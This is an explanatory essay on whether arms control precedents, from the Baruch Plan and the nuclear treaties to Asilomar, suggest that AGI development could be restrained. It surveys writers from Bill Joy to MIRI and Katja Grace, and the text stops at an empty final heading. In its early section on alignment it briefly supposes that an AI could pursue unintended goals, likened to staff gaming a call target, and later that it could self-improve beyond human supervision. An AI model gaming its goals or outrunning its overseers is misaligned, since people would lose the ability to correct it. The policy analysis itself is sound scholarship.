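# Arms control precedents in the debate over restraining AGI

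## What is being compared when AGI is set beside nuclear and biological weapons?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Some researchers think governments may have to limit its development. Whether governments could do so is disputed, and both sides argue from history. Doubters point to the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, to nuclear treaties that came slowly, to a ban on biological weapons without inspections, and to a brief voluntary halt in genetic research. Others point to technologies that people did hold back, such as lasers that blind soldiers and the cloning of human beings. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

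A chess program that beats every human player may still be unable to write a letter, whereas AGI could write letters, do tax returns and plan laboratory experiments. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the debate about limits concerns superintelligence, with AGI seen as the stage before it because AI that can do AI research might speed up its own improvement.

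The case for limits rests largely on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. If a call-centre manager pays staff by the number of calls they close, for example, some will learn to hang up on customers, which meets the target but isn't what the manager wanted. A similar mistake could be impossible to correct in a system more capable than its supervisors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite human extinction from misaligned superintelligence as one danger, along with geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that favours an international halt.

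### The vocabulary of limits

Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that someone could build. Arms control is a narrower term for agreement between states to limit the development, possession or use of weapons. Non-proliferation means keeping a technology from spreading to those who lack it, while some who have it keep it. A moratorium is a temporary halt to a kind of research or development.

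Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Suppose two shopkeepers agree to close on Sundays. Each can look across the street and see whether the other's shutters are down. If they agree instead to take no telephone orders on Sundays, neither can tell whether the other is cheating. Arms control has the same problem, and software is among the harder things to verify, since a missile with a sophisticated program inside may look exactly like one without. Enforcement is separate from verification and covers what the parties do once they have caught a cheat.

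A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful applications, as fertiliser does. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems.

### What a limit can target, and how it can arise

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth sort past limits on weapons by the stage of development or use at which they apply. A simplified version of their scheme has four targets, each with a possible counterpart in AI.

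| Target | A past limit | A possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The 1974 halt to some genetic experiments | A ban on work towards more efficient training methods |
| Production | The bans on land mines and cluster munitions | A ban on training any system with more than a set amount of compute |
| Possession | The caps on American and Soviet missiles | Rules on who may hold large stocks of chips, or a finished model |
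| Use | The 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas in war | A ban on giving AI a role in launching nuclear weapons |

How much a control on AI can achieve depends on what it targets. A cap on missiles works because every extra missile costs money and takes up space. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Meta, for example, tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but the model leaked. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the later journal version of the study, explain that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, whereas using the finished model takes far less compute. They conclude that training is the most effective point at which to control access through compute. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues for a ban on AI research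 as well as on large training runs, because progress comes from both better algorithms and more chips, and a ban on one would let it continue through the other.

States can limit weapons by treaty, but a limit need not be legally binding to work. The members of the Australia Group, founded in 1985, control exports useful for chemical and biological weapons under an informal arrangement, and CNAS found that legal status had little to do with whether past agreements succeeded. States have also practised tacit mutual restraint, in which each side holds back because the other does, without a signed agreement. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs during the Cold War.

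One party may also restrain itself without any agreement, though strictly this is not arms control. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet, partly out of self-interest, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught with one. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." In AI, the party deciding alone could as easily be a company as a state. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, describes two ways a developer could do this. A developer that is ahead can spend its lead on safety work without falling behind, which he calls burning a lead, but this can last only as long as the lead does. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept that others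 will pass it, but those who stay in go on creating the danger.

### Four precedents

The same few cases come up again and again.

- **The Baruch Plan.** In June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of atomic energy. No agreement followed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.
- **The nuclear treaties.** A partial ban on nuclear tests dates from 1963, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Agreements on the size of the American and Soviet arsenals began in 1972.
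- **The Biological Weapons Convention.** This treaty, which prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972. It took effect in 1975.
- **The Asilomar moratorium.** In July 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

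### The pessimistic argument

Writers who draw a gloomy lesson from these cases rarely set it out step by step. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Past limits on dangerous technologies came after the weapon existed, or lacked enforcement.
2. AGI will leave governments less time than those technologies did, or will demand stricter compliance.
3. Governments will do about as well with AGI as they did in the past.
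4. Therefore limits on AGI would come too late or be too weak.

The assumption that governments will perform as before usually goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

*Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that nuclear treaties followed a demonstration of the weapon, while a pause in AI would have to come before superintelligence exists. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the world what the bomb could do, but superintelligence may give no such warning until it is too late to act. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* takes the bleaker view that a warning would not help much anyway. It imagines a country whose politicians have clear evidence of a dangerous technology, credible experts and several years in which to respond. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) would welcome an indefinite postponement of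 machines that nobody can show to be safe, but thinks the historical record gives no reason to count on one.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements but only two other major ones since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-defunct treaty on conventional forces in Europe. This is less reason for pessimism than it seems, because an agreement can hold without inspectors. CNAS notes that the 1925 ban on using gas in war had no formal verification, and attributes compliance mostly to fear of retaliation in kind.

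The more serious difficulty is that a treaty on superintelligence would need stricter compliance. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and many people count that as a success for non-proliferation because far more could have built them. Nine states with misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster, and Scher argues that even one would be, because superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere. A treaty on warheads can still work if a few are hidden, but if the pessimists are right about superintelligence, a treaty against it would fail after a single successful violation.

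### The optimistic counter-argument

The reply has the same shape.

1. States and scientists have held back valuable or dangerous technologies, in some cases before anyone had put them to use.
2. Many of those limits did good even though some parties broke them.
3. AGI has features that favour restraint: its developers need large numbers of chips, which inspectors can find and count, and a misaligned system would endanger the people who built it.
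4. Therefore limits on AGI could come in time and be strong enough to matter.

Lamberth and Scharre give considerable evidence that limits can come early. States have agreed in advance to ban blinding lasers, nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and military bases on the moon. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that such bans can be easier because no army yet depends on the weapon. They add that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and few people expect AGI to be one of those.

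Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that value alone does not make a technology inevitable. Her examples of work that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons include nuclear energy, human cloning and human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred those trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. The vaccine case shows that a very useful technology can be delayed for decades, but it differs from AGI in that no government feared a rival would get the vaccine first.

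The claim about shared danger matters because it can change how a country responds to fear of a rival. In an example from Carlsmith that uses invented numbers, two countries each put the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if they build superintelligence first, 60 per cent if their competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush has reason to rush too, since that lowers the risk and gives it the better position if humanity survives. A country that expects its competitor to wait would add 40 percentage points of risk by rushing, and may well prefer to wait. In an ordinary arms race each side gains by building regardless of what the other does, but here holding back can be better for both, so long as each believes the other will do it. This depends on both governments taking the danger seriously, since, as Carlsmith says, a government that does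 not believe in it will rush regardless.

The two arguments also differ on how much an imperfect limit is worth. Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, because it gives researchers more time to work on alignment. A limit that fails after three years is worth much less to someone who expects alignment to take decades. This disagreement is about alignment, so the history of treaties can't settle it.

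### Precedent and analogy

The pessimist concludes that limits *would* fail and the optimist that they *could* succeed. Both may be right, because they use history differently. A precedent shows that people have done something before. An analogy is a claim that two situations work alike, so that the outcome of one is a guide to the outcome of the other. If a family once drove from Paris to Warsaw in a day in summer, there is a precedent for the trip, but whether they can do it again in January depends on how similar winter roads are to summer ones.

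International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visit nuclear sites in dozens of countries. This precedent shows that states can agree to let foreigners into sensitive facilities. It is much weaker evidence that inspectors in a data centre would find what they were looking for, because, as CNAS points out, a state could change its software after they left.

Advocates of a halt to AI development themselves distinguish precedents from analogies. The essay in MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) treats nuclear non-proliferation, arms reduction and technology bans as useful precedents for a halt but unsatisfactory analogies. Non-proliferation keeps an existing weapon from spreading, whereas the halt MIRI wants would stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building the dangerous system in the first place. Scher similarly cites treaties to show that people have done things like this before,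 but does not take them to mean that doing it for AI would be easy.

An analogy has to be tested feature by feature. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six features to look for in a past case: a threat whose timing is hard to predict, little experience of it, a difficult problem of global coordination, a need for careful advance work, strong personal incentives for policy-makers to solve the problem, and worldwide stakes. Smallpox eradication is a good precedent for global cooperation but fits these features poorly, because the disease was thousands of years old when the campaign began and several countries had already eliminated it at home.

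Hatz defends a looser use of history. In her review, writers drew on the nuclear case for a vocabulary of deterrence and stability, for warnings about what not to do, and for proof that serious people once considered very ambitious proposals. None of these uses requires AI to resemble the bomb closely, but forecasting does. Pessimists about restraint assume that governments will behave as they did over nuclear weapons, and also that AGI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make it harder to control. They have to explain why the differences that might help, such as the danger to the builder, count for less. Optimists can use a list of restrained technologies to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but the list cannot show that a limit on AGI would hold unless AGI shares whatever made those other limits hold.

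Some parts of a halt have few precedents. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development can proceed without the dangers they list, so the agreement would need a way to decide when its purpose had been met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys how earlier treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. Most have rules for a state that wants to leave, but none sets out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse.

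## Who brought these precedents into the AI debate, and what did they conclude?

The comparison between AI and the weapons of the twentieth century reached a wide public in the spring of 2000, when the magazine Wired published Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology, so he was clearly not hostile to computing. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines that were more intelligent than people and might compete with them for resources.

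### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Joy thought the world had handled the atomic bomb badly and was about to repeat the mistake. Markoff (2000), a journalist who interviewed him about the essay, reports that Joy wanted scientists to find the path that physicists did not take during the Second World War. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, quotes Joy as regretting that the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists together to discuss arms control since 1957, began about 15 years too late. Joy also feared that an arms race over the new technologies would be very hard to end once it started.

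Bill Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This was an unusually strong demand, because most arms control leaves research alone. As a precedent, he cited the United States government's decision to stop developing biological weapons.

The precedent fits badly. A government that gives up its own weapons programme can order its laboratories to stop, but Joy himself said that companies were driving most of the new technologies, and he told Markoff he doubted that anyone could rein them in. His account of the danger also worked against his remedy. He thought the new technologies worse than the bomb because small groups could develop them without large facilities or rare raw materials, but those are what inspectors look for. Joy answered that scientists would have to adopt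 strict codes of ethics. He also suggested a verification regime like that for biological weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so it offered little to copy. The reviewer in The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) did not think the suggestion very practical.

### The replies to Joy

Most industry leaders politely dismissed the proposal as hysterical pessimism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*. Those who argued against it mostly accepted that some of the dangers were real but disputed that anyone could agree to stop.

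The angriest reply was the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute promoted the use of technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and its reply, written by a philosopher, called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. It argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so a ban on Joy's technologies would surely fail too. Such a ban would be harder to enforce because it would have to bind every company, government and hidden group in the world, and billions of people wanted the medicines and materials that the technologies might bring. A partial ban would be worse than none, because only responsible people would obey it. The paper concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves.

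Non-proliferation failed as a total ban but did slow the spread of weapons. Joy thought a single group could cause a catastrophe, so he needed something close to a total ban. The argument that non-proliferation failed is therefore strong against him, but much weaker against someone who only wants to buy time.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, shared many of Joy's fears but disagreed about how much to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that a company or country that abandoned a whole field would commit economic suicide, and that the work would go underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment, or could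 design devices that must fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server.

Kurzweil's own test case was the computer virus. When viruses first appeared, people worried that they might destroy computer networks, but defences kept pace, and he put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers. Viruses are frequent and seldom deadly, so defenders have had many chances to learn from their mistakes, whereas Joy worried about a first mistake that would leave nobody to learn from it. Kurzweil replied that society would respond far more intensely to a threat that could kill on a large scale, which is plausible if the threat gives some warning.

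John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear history. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, recalled that futurists of the 1950s expected a miniature nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, worried scientists, regulators, the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and antiproliferation treaties slowed the industry "to a crawl". Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetically modified food, where the agricultural company Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds and other firms faced consumer boycotts. They argued that Joy had considered the technology but left out the society around it. On this view, his warning might even help to prevent what he predicted.

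The slowdown in nuclear power is good evidence that a society can restrain a profitable industry without any grand agreement. But it followed accidents that people could see, and a country with fewer reactors did not fall behind its rivals in weapons as a result. Brown and Duguid also thought worries about intelligent robots were premature, because computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense. They were confident that society would respond partly because they thought it had plenty of time.

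The physicist Freeman Dyson was also willing to wait. *Weapons and Hope*, a 2003 editorial in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts his debate with Joy. Dyson pointed to biologists who had assessed the risks of new genetic knowledge and given up some applications without curbing the science. He argued that nobody can predict the risks or benefits of a major discovery at its start, so scientists should proceed and deal with dangers as they emerge. That approach works when the first accident is survivable, but people worried about superintelligence deny that it would be.

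A writer for Beliefnet (2000) took Joy's problem as a reason for stronger international institutions. The writer noted that people already worried about biological weapons, argued that with such agents it isn't enough for a country to police its own territory, and expected the trend to push states towards world governance. In 2000 and 2001 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held meetings on new technologies, and a working group took up Joy's claim that existing laws and institutions were dangerously inadequate, according to the Academy's *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences*. Hughes (2007), a public policy scholar, compared the regulation of biotechnology and nanotechnology with earlier efforts to regulate nuclear technology. By then ETC, a campaign group, had called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety issues had been investigated.

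### What separates software from bombs

By the end of the 2000s, the failure of non-proliferation had become a common argument against regulating AI. According to Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), several writers wanted regulation to slow progress towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself too fast for people to supervise. Opponents replied that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt, and some drew an analogy with nuclear weapons. Shulman presents the opponents' view only to question it and doesn't name them, though the Extropy Institute's reply to Joy fits the description well.

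Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), asked how the nuclear case differs from the AI case. Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011) identify three differences.

The first is how much the winner could gain. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States had a monopoly for four years, but keeping it by force would have taken enormous resources and many lives. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might put a state many technological generations ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely. This gives states a stronger reason to race than they had with the bomb, but also a stronger reason to prevent a race, since whoever comes second may lose everything.

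The second difference is that the danger begins during development. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations showed this was extremely improbable. A formal study confirmed it in 1946, after the tests, which would have been too late if the calculations had been wrong. Shulman and Armstrong conclude that the record is weak evidence of whether leaders would delay a decisive weapon to avoid a larger risk to humanity, because leaders never faced that choice with the bomb. It therefore gives little support to either optimists or pessimists about whether leaders would stop.

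The third difference concerns verification and enforcement. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so a treaty would require very intrusive monitoring of both. Enforcement would also be harder, because other states can punish a country they catch building bombs, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become too powerful to punish.

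They concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to do. Because AI brings such large benefits, they thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They were more hopeful about an agreement that prevented a race, allowed careful development and shared the benefits among all the powers. Their pessimism about verification is partly out of date. Computers seemed easy to hide when they wrote, but training a leading system now takes a very large number of chips, which inspectors could count.

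Shulman and Armstrong also suggested a way round the enforcement problem. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use it to enforce safety rules and proceed slowly from then on. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* contains a harsher version of the idea. A famous scientist in a country called Nacirema ("American" spelled backwards) proposes giving the rival power an ultimatum to submit to inspection and prove that it is not developing the technology, or be destroyed. Nacirema's position resembles that of the United States when it alone had the bomb. Both schemes rely on the leading power to enforce the rules instead of on agreement between equals, so they work only if that power can be trusted.

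Other writers of these years used nuclear history to predict how the AI race would unfold. A writer at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, cited the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as signs that the American government makes technical breakthroughs when it really tries. The writer concluded that governments would probably come to dominate AI. If so, a treaty between governments would at least bind the parties leading its development.

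*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses a mathematical model rather than historical precedents. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information. This last result complicates analogies with arms control, where knowing more about a rival usually reduces tension, although the model describes competitors who have made no agreement.

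### MIRI looks for better analogies

Each of these writers picked a case and argued from it. In 2013 MIRI tried to choose its cases more systematically. It asked Jonah Sinick to examine how well policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the invention of AGI, and promised to publish their whole email exchange whatever he found. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarizes the exchange.

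Sinick and his correspondent at MIRI checked past cases against the six features set out in the previous section. They compared the 2008 financial crisis and the eradication of smallpox most fully.

| Feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Smallpox eradication |
|---|---|---|
| Timing hard to predict | Largely shared, though crises recur with some regularity | Not shared: the disease was millennia old |
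| Little experience of the threat | Weakly shared: new in degree, not in kind | Partly shared: the first eradication of a disease, but several nations had eliminated it at home |
| Difficult global coordination | Fairly close: a national problem, but one spread over many actors | Difficult and global, but of a different kind |
| Careful work needed in advance | Unclear | Partly shared: most of the work came before the campaign began |
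| Personal incentives for policy-makers | Mixed: reputations were at stake, but some key figures earned large bonuses | Financial: routine vaccination cost the United States about $100 million in 1968 |
| Worldwide stakes | Smaller than AGI's, but closer than in the other risks Sinick examined | Shared: about 2 million deaths a year by 1966 |

MIRI judged smallpox only somewhat analogous and the financial crisis the most informative case. Sinick called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI risk successfully. It hurt a very broad range of people, including many in power, yet policy-makers failed to recognise the problem and prevent it. He saw two causes that might recur with AGI. Key officials were overconfident and ignored unlikely disasters, as when they dismissed the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. Some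 risks also fell outside every agency's remit, so each agency could assume that someone else would deal with them.

Climate change turned out to be a poor guide. Its harms fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have much less personal reason to act than they would with AGI. Sinick put the typical loss at about 20 per cent of income a year for the poorest, which is serious but far below the stakes MIRI sees in AI. Slow progress on emissions is therefore weak evidence of what governments would do if their own lives were in danger. Geomagnetic storms, bursts of solar activity that can damage satellites and power grids, were too small a threat to compare. Even the highest estimate of their damage, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion.

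Sinick looked only briefly at three more cases. He found that experts disagreed widely about the risk of cyberwarfare, and that a proper assessment would take dozens of hours. For chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, he summarised the first 100 pages of one book. Governments may have solved that problem surprisingly quickly, though people dispute whether they were quick enough. Leaders seem to have made many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Sinick argued that even a 1 per cent chance of full nuclear war counts as evidence against elites, because they had every personal reason to avoid it. He called this a guess that nobody should take too seriously.

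MIRI made clear that the study deserves very little weight, since it had looked at only a few cases and could draw no confident conclusions about its main questions. The account of the financial crisis relied on a single book by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. Nuclear proliferation and recombinant DNA, the two precedents most relevant here, appear only on a list of cases to investigate later. The study also asked a broader question than whether governments can hold back a technology. The case closest to that question is chlorofluorocarbons, a useful product that the world had to do without, and it also looked the most encouraging.

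### The years of dismissal

MIRI's list of further cases could have started a research programme, but the people most worried about AI largely stopped discussing whether anyone could slow it down, according to Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In her December 2022 essay, Grace caricatures the previous 15 years as a conversation. Some people try to save the world by designing a godlike, perfectly good AI, and eventually give up. When others ask whether they should try to stop people from building dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating large numbers of people, and that they may be arrogant but they aren't delusional.

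Her evidence comes from her own part of the AI safety community, and she allows that people in Washington or in other circles may have had different conversations. She notes that the community did think about related ideas, such as not actively speeding AI up or coordinating later, but found that it had not seriously considered slowing AI down now.

The reasons for dismissal come largely from her account. She summarises a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, which raised three objections.

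1. If people worried about safety slow AI down, they will mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies. More reckless developers will get there first.
2. Coordination might prevent such a race, but coordinating the whole world is extremely difficult, and some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to.
3. Campaigning for slower progress betrays the researchers who are building AI. Many of them are friends of the safety community, and their goodwill helps to keep safety on the agenda inside the companies.

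As Grace presents them, none of these objections refers to a treaty or a past technology. Neither does the statement she quotes from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who predicted that regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like scientific research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He also predicted that the attempt would lead AI researchers to see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever." Grace reports a similar worry from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading laboratories. These are judgments about present-day politics, and the history of arms control entered mostly as background. Grace did sense one historical assumption behind them, that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard-of, and she answered it with a list of technologies that people have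 delayed, which a later section examines.

She replied to Alexander's first objection with a game. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds, that player takes the other's 10 units. She then added a chance that building destroys everything both players own. The table shows what one player can expect.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Your choice | If your rival builds | If your rival holds back |
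|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build | −1 | +9 |
| None | Hold back | −10 | 0 |
| 50 per cent | Build | −6 | −1 |
| 50 per cent | Hold back | −10 | 0 |
| Certain | Build | −11 | −11 |
| Certain | Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Building is always the better choice if it carries no risk of destruction, and never if destruction is certain. At a 50 per cent risk, each player does best to copy the other, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries.

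The kind of game also depends on *p*, the chance of destruction. Building alone brings 9 − 20*p*, which falls below zero once *p* passes 45 per cent. Building against a rival who also builds brings −1 − 10*p*, which stays above the −10 for losing everything to the rival until *p* reaches 90 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each player does best by copying the other. Grace says that she made up the numbers, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. A larger loss would lower the 45 per cent threshold and so widen the range in which mutual restraint is stable. Alexander's first objection therefore assumes either a low risk or a rival who is certain to build, though the game doesn't show that governments would hold back.

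In a more elaborate model of hers, one player faces a rival who puts everything into speed. Misaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in something mediocre, and half of any safety work the first player does also protects the rival. Counterintuitively, her numbers imply that the first player should still put everything into safety and let the rival win, because that makes the rival's victory much safer. Different assumptions give different answers, and she claims only that the case for racing is far from obvious.

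Grace thinks the second objection pictures coordination too narrowly, as a single treaty that binds every country against its own interests. She notes that people all over the world coordinate on not eating sand, since almost nobody wants to eat it. If AI is as dangerous as its critics believe, spreading good information could achieve some of the coordination. She also mentions that around 1940, without a treaty, the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged to keep nuclear research from helping Germany, and she suggests that AI journals could similarly verify results and withhold the details. Those scientists were cooperating against a common enemy, so their arrangement is a better model for allied laboratories than for rivals.

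On the third objection, she disputed the word "betrayal". Many AI researchers share the fear, and in surveys the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. She argued that asking such people for caution is not an attack on them, though she accepted that some might retaliate.

Her main complaint was that people were less ambitious about slowing AI than about technical alignment. Enormous difficulties in alignment, she wrote, made people enthusiastic about enormous efforts, whereas a similar difficulty in slowing AI was enough to end the conversation. She also noticed that people often treated any delay short of forever as worthless, and any regulation that missed one dangerous project as useless. The charge is fair as far as it goes, and MIRI itself has since changed course, with Scher and colleagues drafting their proposal for an international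 halt there in 2025. The double standard may have some justification, since a small group can solve a technical problem without anyone else's permission, while a halt needs the consent of people who disagree with it. But the difference is smaller than it seems, because a small group that solved alignment would still have to persuade every other developer to use the solution, or else build superintelligence before anyone less careful could.

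## Why did the Baruch Plan fail, and what does its failure show?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting the technology under an international authority. By the end of the year the negotiations had failed. Pessimists about AGI can point out that the danger was plain, that leading scientists had explained it, and that the United States and the Soviet Union raced anyway. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI and other powerful new technologies, though they acknowledge that a single case can prove little.

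### Ownership instead of inspection

Some physicists wanted talks before the bomb existed. Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged each of them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating over it. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Few people knew about the bomb until Hiroshima, in August 1945. Proposals for controlling it then multiplied, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to consider them.

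To settle the American position there, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run the government's Tennessee Valley electricity scheme, chaired them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, did most of the drafting. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain that they began by trying to design an inspection system and became convinced that inspection alone could not work.

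Reactors that generate electricity also produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. If a treaty allowed every country to run such reactors but banned bombs, inspectors would have to work out what each country meant to do with its plutonium, while that country had the material to hand and a rival to worry about. The consultants concluded that no inspection could give reasonable security under those conditions, and that the ban itself would tempt countries to cheat.

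The consultants proposed to take the dangerous activities away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would own all the world's uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy, and would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. Inspectors would then no longer have to judge anyone's intentions, because a national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose. The consultants called the mere opening of such a mine a "red light", since it would be enough to show a violation.

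The consultants also favoured ownership because they feared that an agency limited to inspection would soon know too little to recognise a new route to the bomb. The plants that separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were easy to find because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but later plants might not be. An authority that did its own research would stay ahead, and it could attract good scientists, who would not want to spend their careers as inspectors.

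Countries would keep the activities the consultants thought safe, including most research and some power reactors. These reactors would run on "denatured" fuel, mixed so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it, though the consultants admitted that a country could undo the mixing with a large enough effort. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after the report came out, and denaturing has never worked as the consultants hoped. The plan needed a clear line between safe and dangerous uses, which depended partly on this speculative technical fix.

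The consultants were also vague about how to get from an American monopoly to international ownership. Barnard and colleagues insisted only that control of raw materials come first. They left the hardest question, when the United States would stop making bombs and give up its stockpile, for governments to negotiate. They reasoned, correctly, that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked once it was running.

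### From Baruch's speech to the end of the commission

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Truman also let him shape the policy, and Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. On 14 June 1946 he presented his own version to the commission.

Baruch made three main changes to the consultants' plan. He wanted to remove the veto that each permanent member of the UN Security Council holds, but only on atomic matters. He wanted swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules, possibly including atomic attack. He also reduced the authority's role, so that private companies could go on mining and refining. Like the consultants, he began with raw materials, and the first step was a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give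 up its bombs at the end.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would then organise the exchange of scientific information and monitor compliance.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
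|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium, including in the Soviet Union | A ban on atomic weapons, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months |
| What comes later | The United States gives up its bombs | Committees share information and check compliance |
| Dangerous facilities | An international authority owns or manages them | They stay in national hands |
| Punishment | Swift international action with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto stays |

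In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention was widely understood as a veto, because no control system could work without the country it was mainly meant to restrain. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The world's stock of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

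### Who would have to go first

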